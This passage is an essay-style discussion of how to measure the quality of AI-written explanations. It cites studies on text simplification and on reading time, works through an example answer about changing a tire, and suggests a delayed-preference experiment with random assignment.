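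Comprehension is the more natural measure for explanations. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), Google researchers randomly assigned 4,563 people to read either original texts or versions that a language model had simplified with as little loss of information as possible. The 31 texts came from fields such as medicine, law and finance. Readers then answered multiple-choice questions about the texts, and those who read the simplified versions rated the task 0.33 points easier on a five-point scale. The same design could test padding, lists or headers by giving different readers the same facts in different forms.

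Extra words take time to read, but word count is only a rough guide to reading time. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) compared human texts with shorter rewrites by language models. The rewrites had a predicted reading time of 115.6 seconds, against 117.1 for the originals. The predicted time per word was slightly longer for the rewrites (233 milliseconds instead of 230), which offset part of the time saved by cutting words. These predictions came from a model, and the study didn't time actual readers.

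At about 230 milliseconds per word, the complete tire answer takes nine seconds longer to read than the 40-word one. The extra time is worthwhile because the driver learns to tighten the nuts. Spending it on sympathetic remarks about flat tires would do little for the driver, unless they enjoyed reading them.

Some faults in an answer appear only after the reader has acted on it. To look for these, researchers could record which answer people prefer at first sight, let them use it, and ask a day later whether they would choose it again. They should randomly assign some people to use the answer they didn't prefer, because otherwise nobody would learn how it would have worked.
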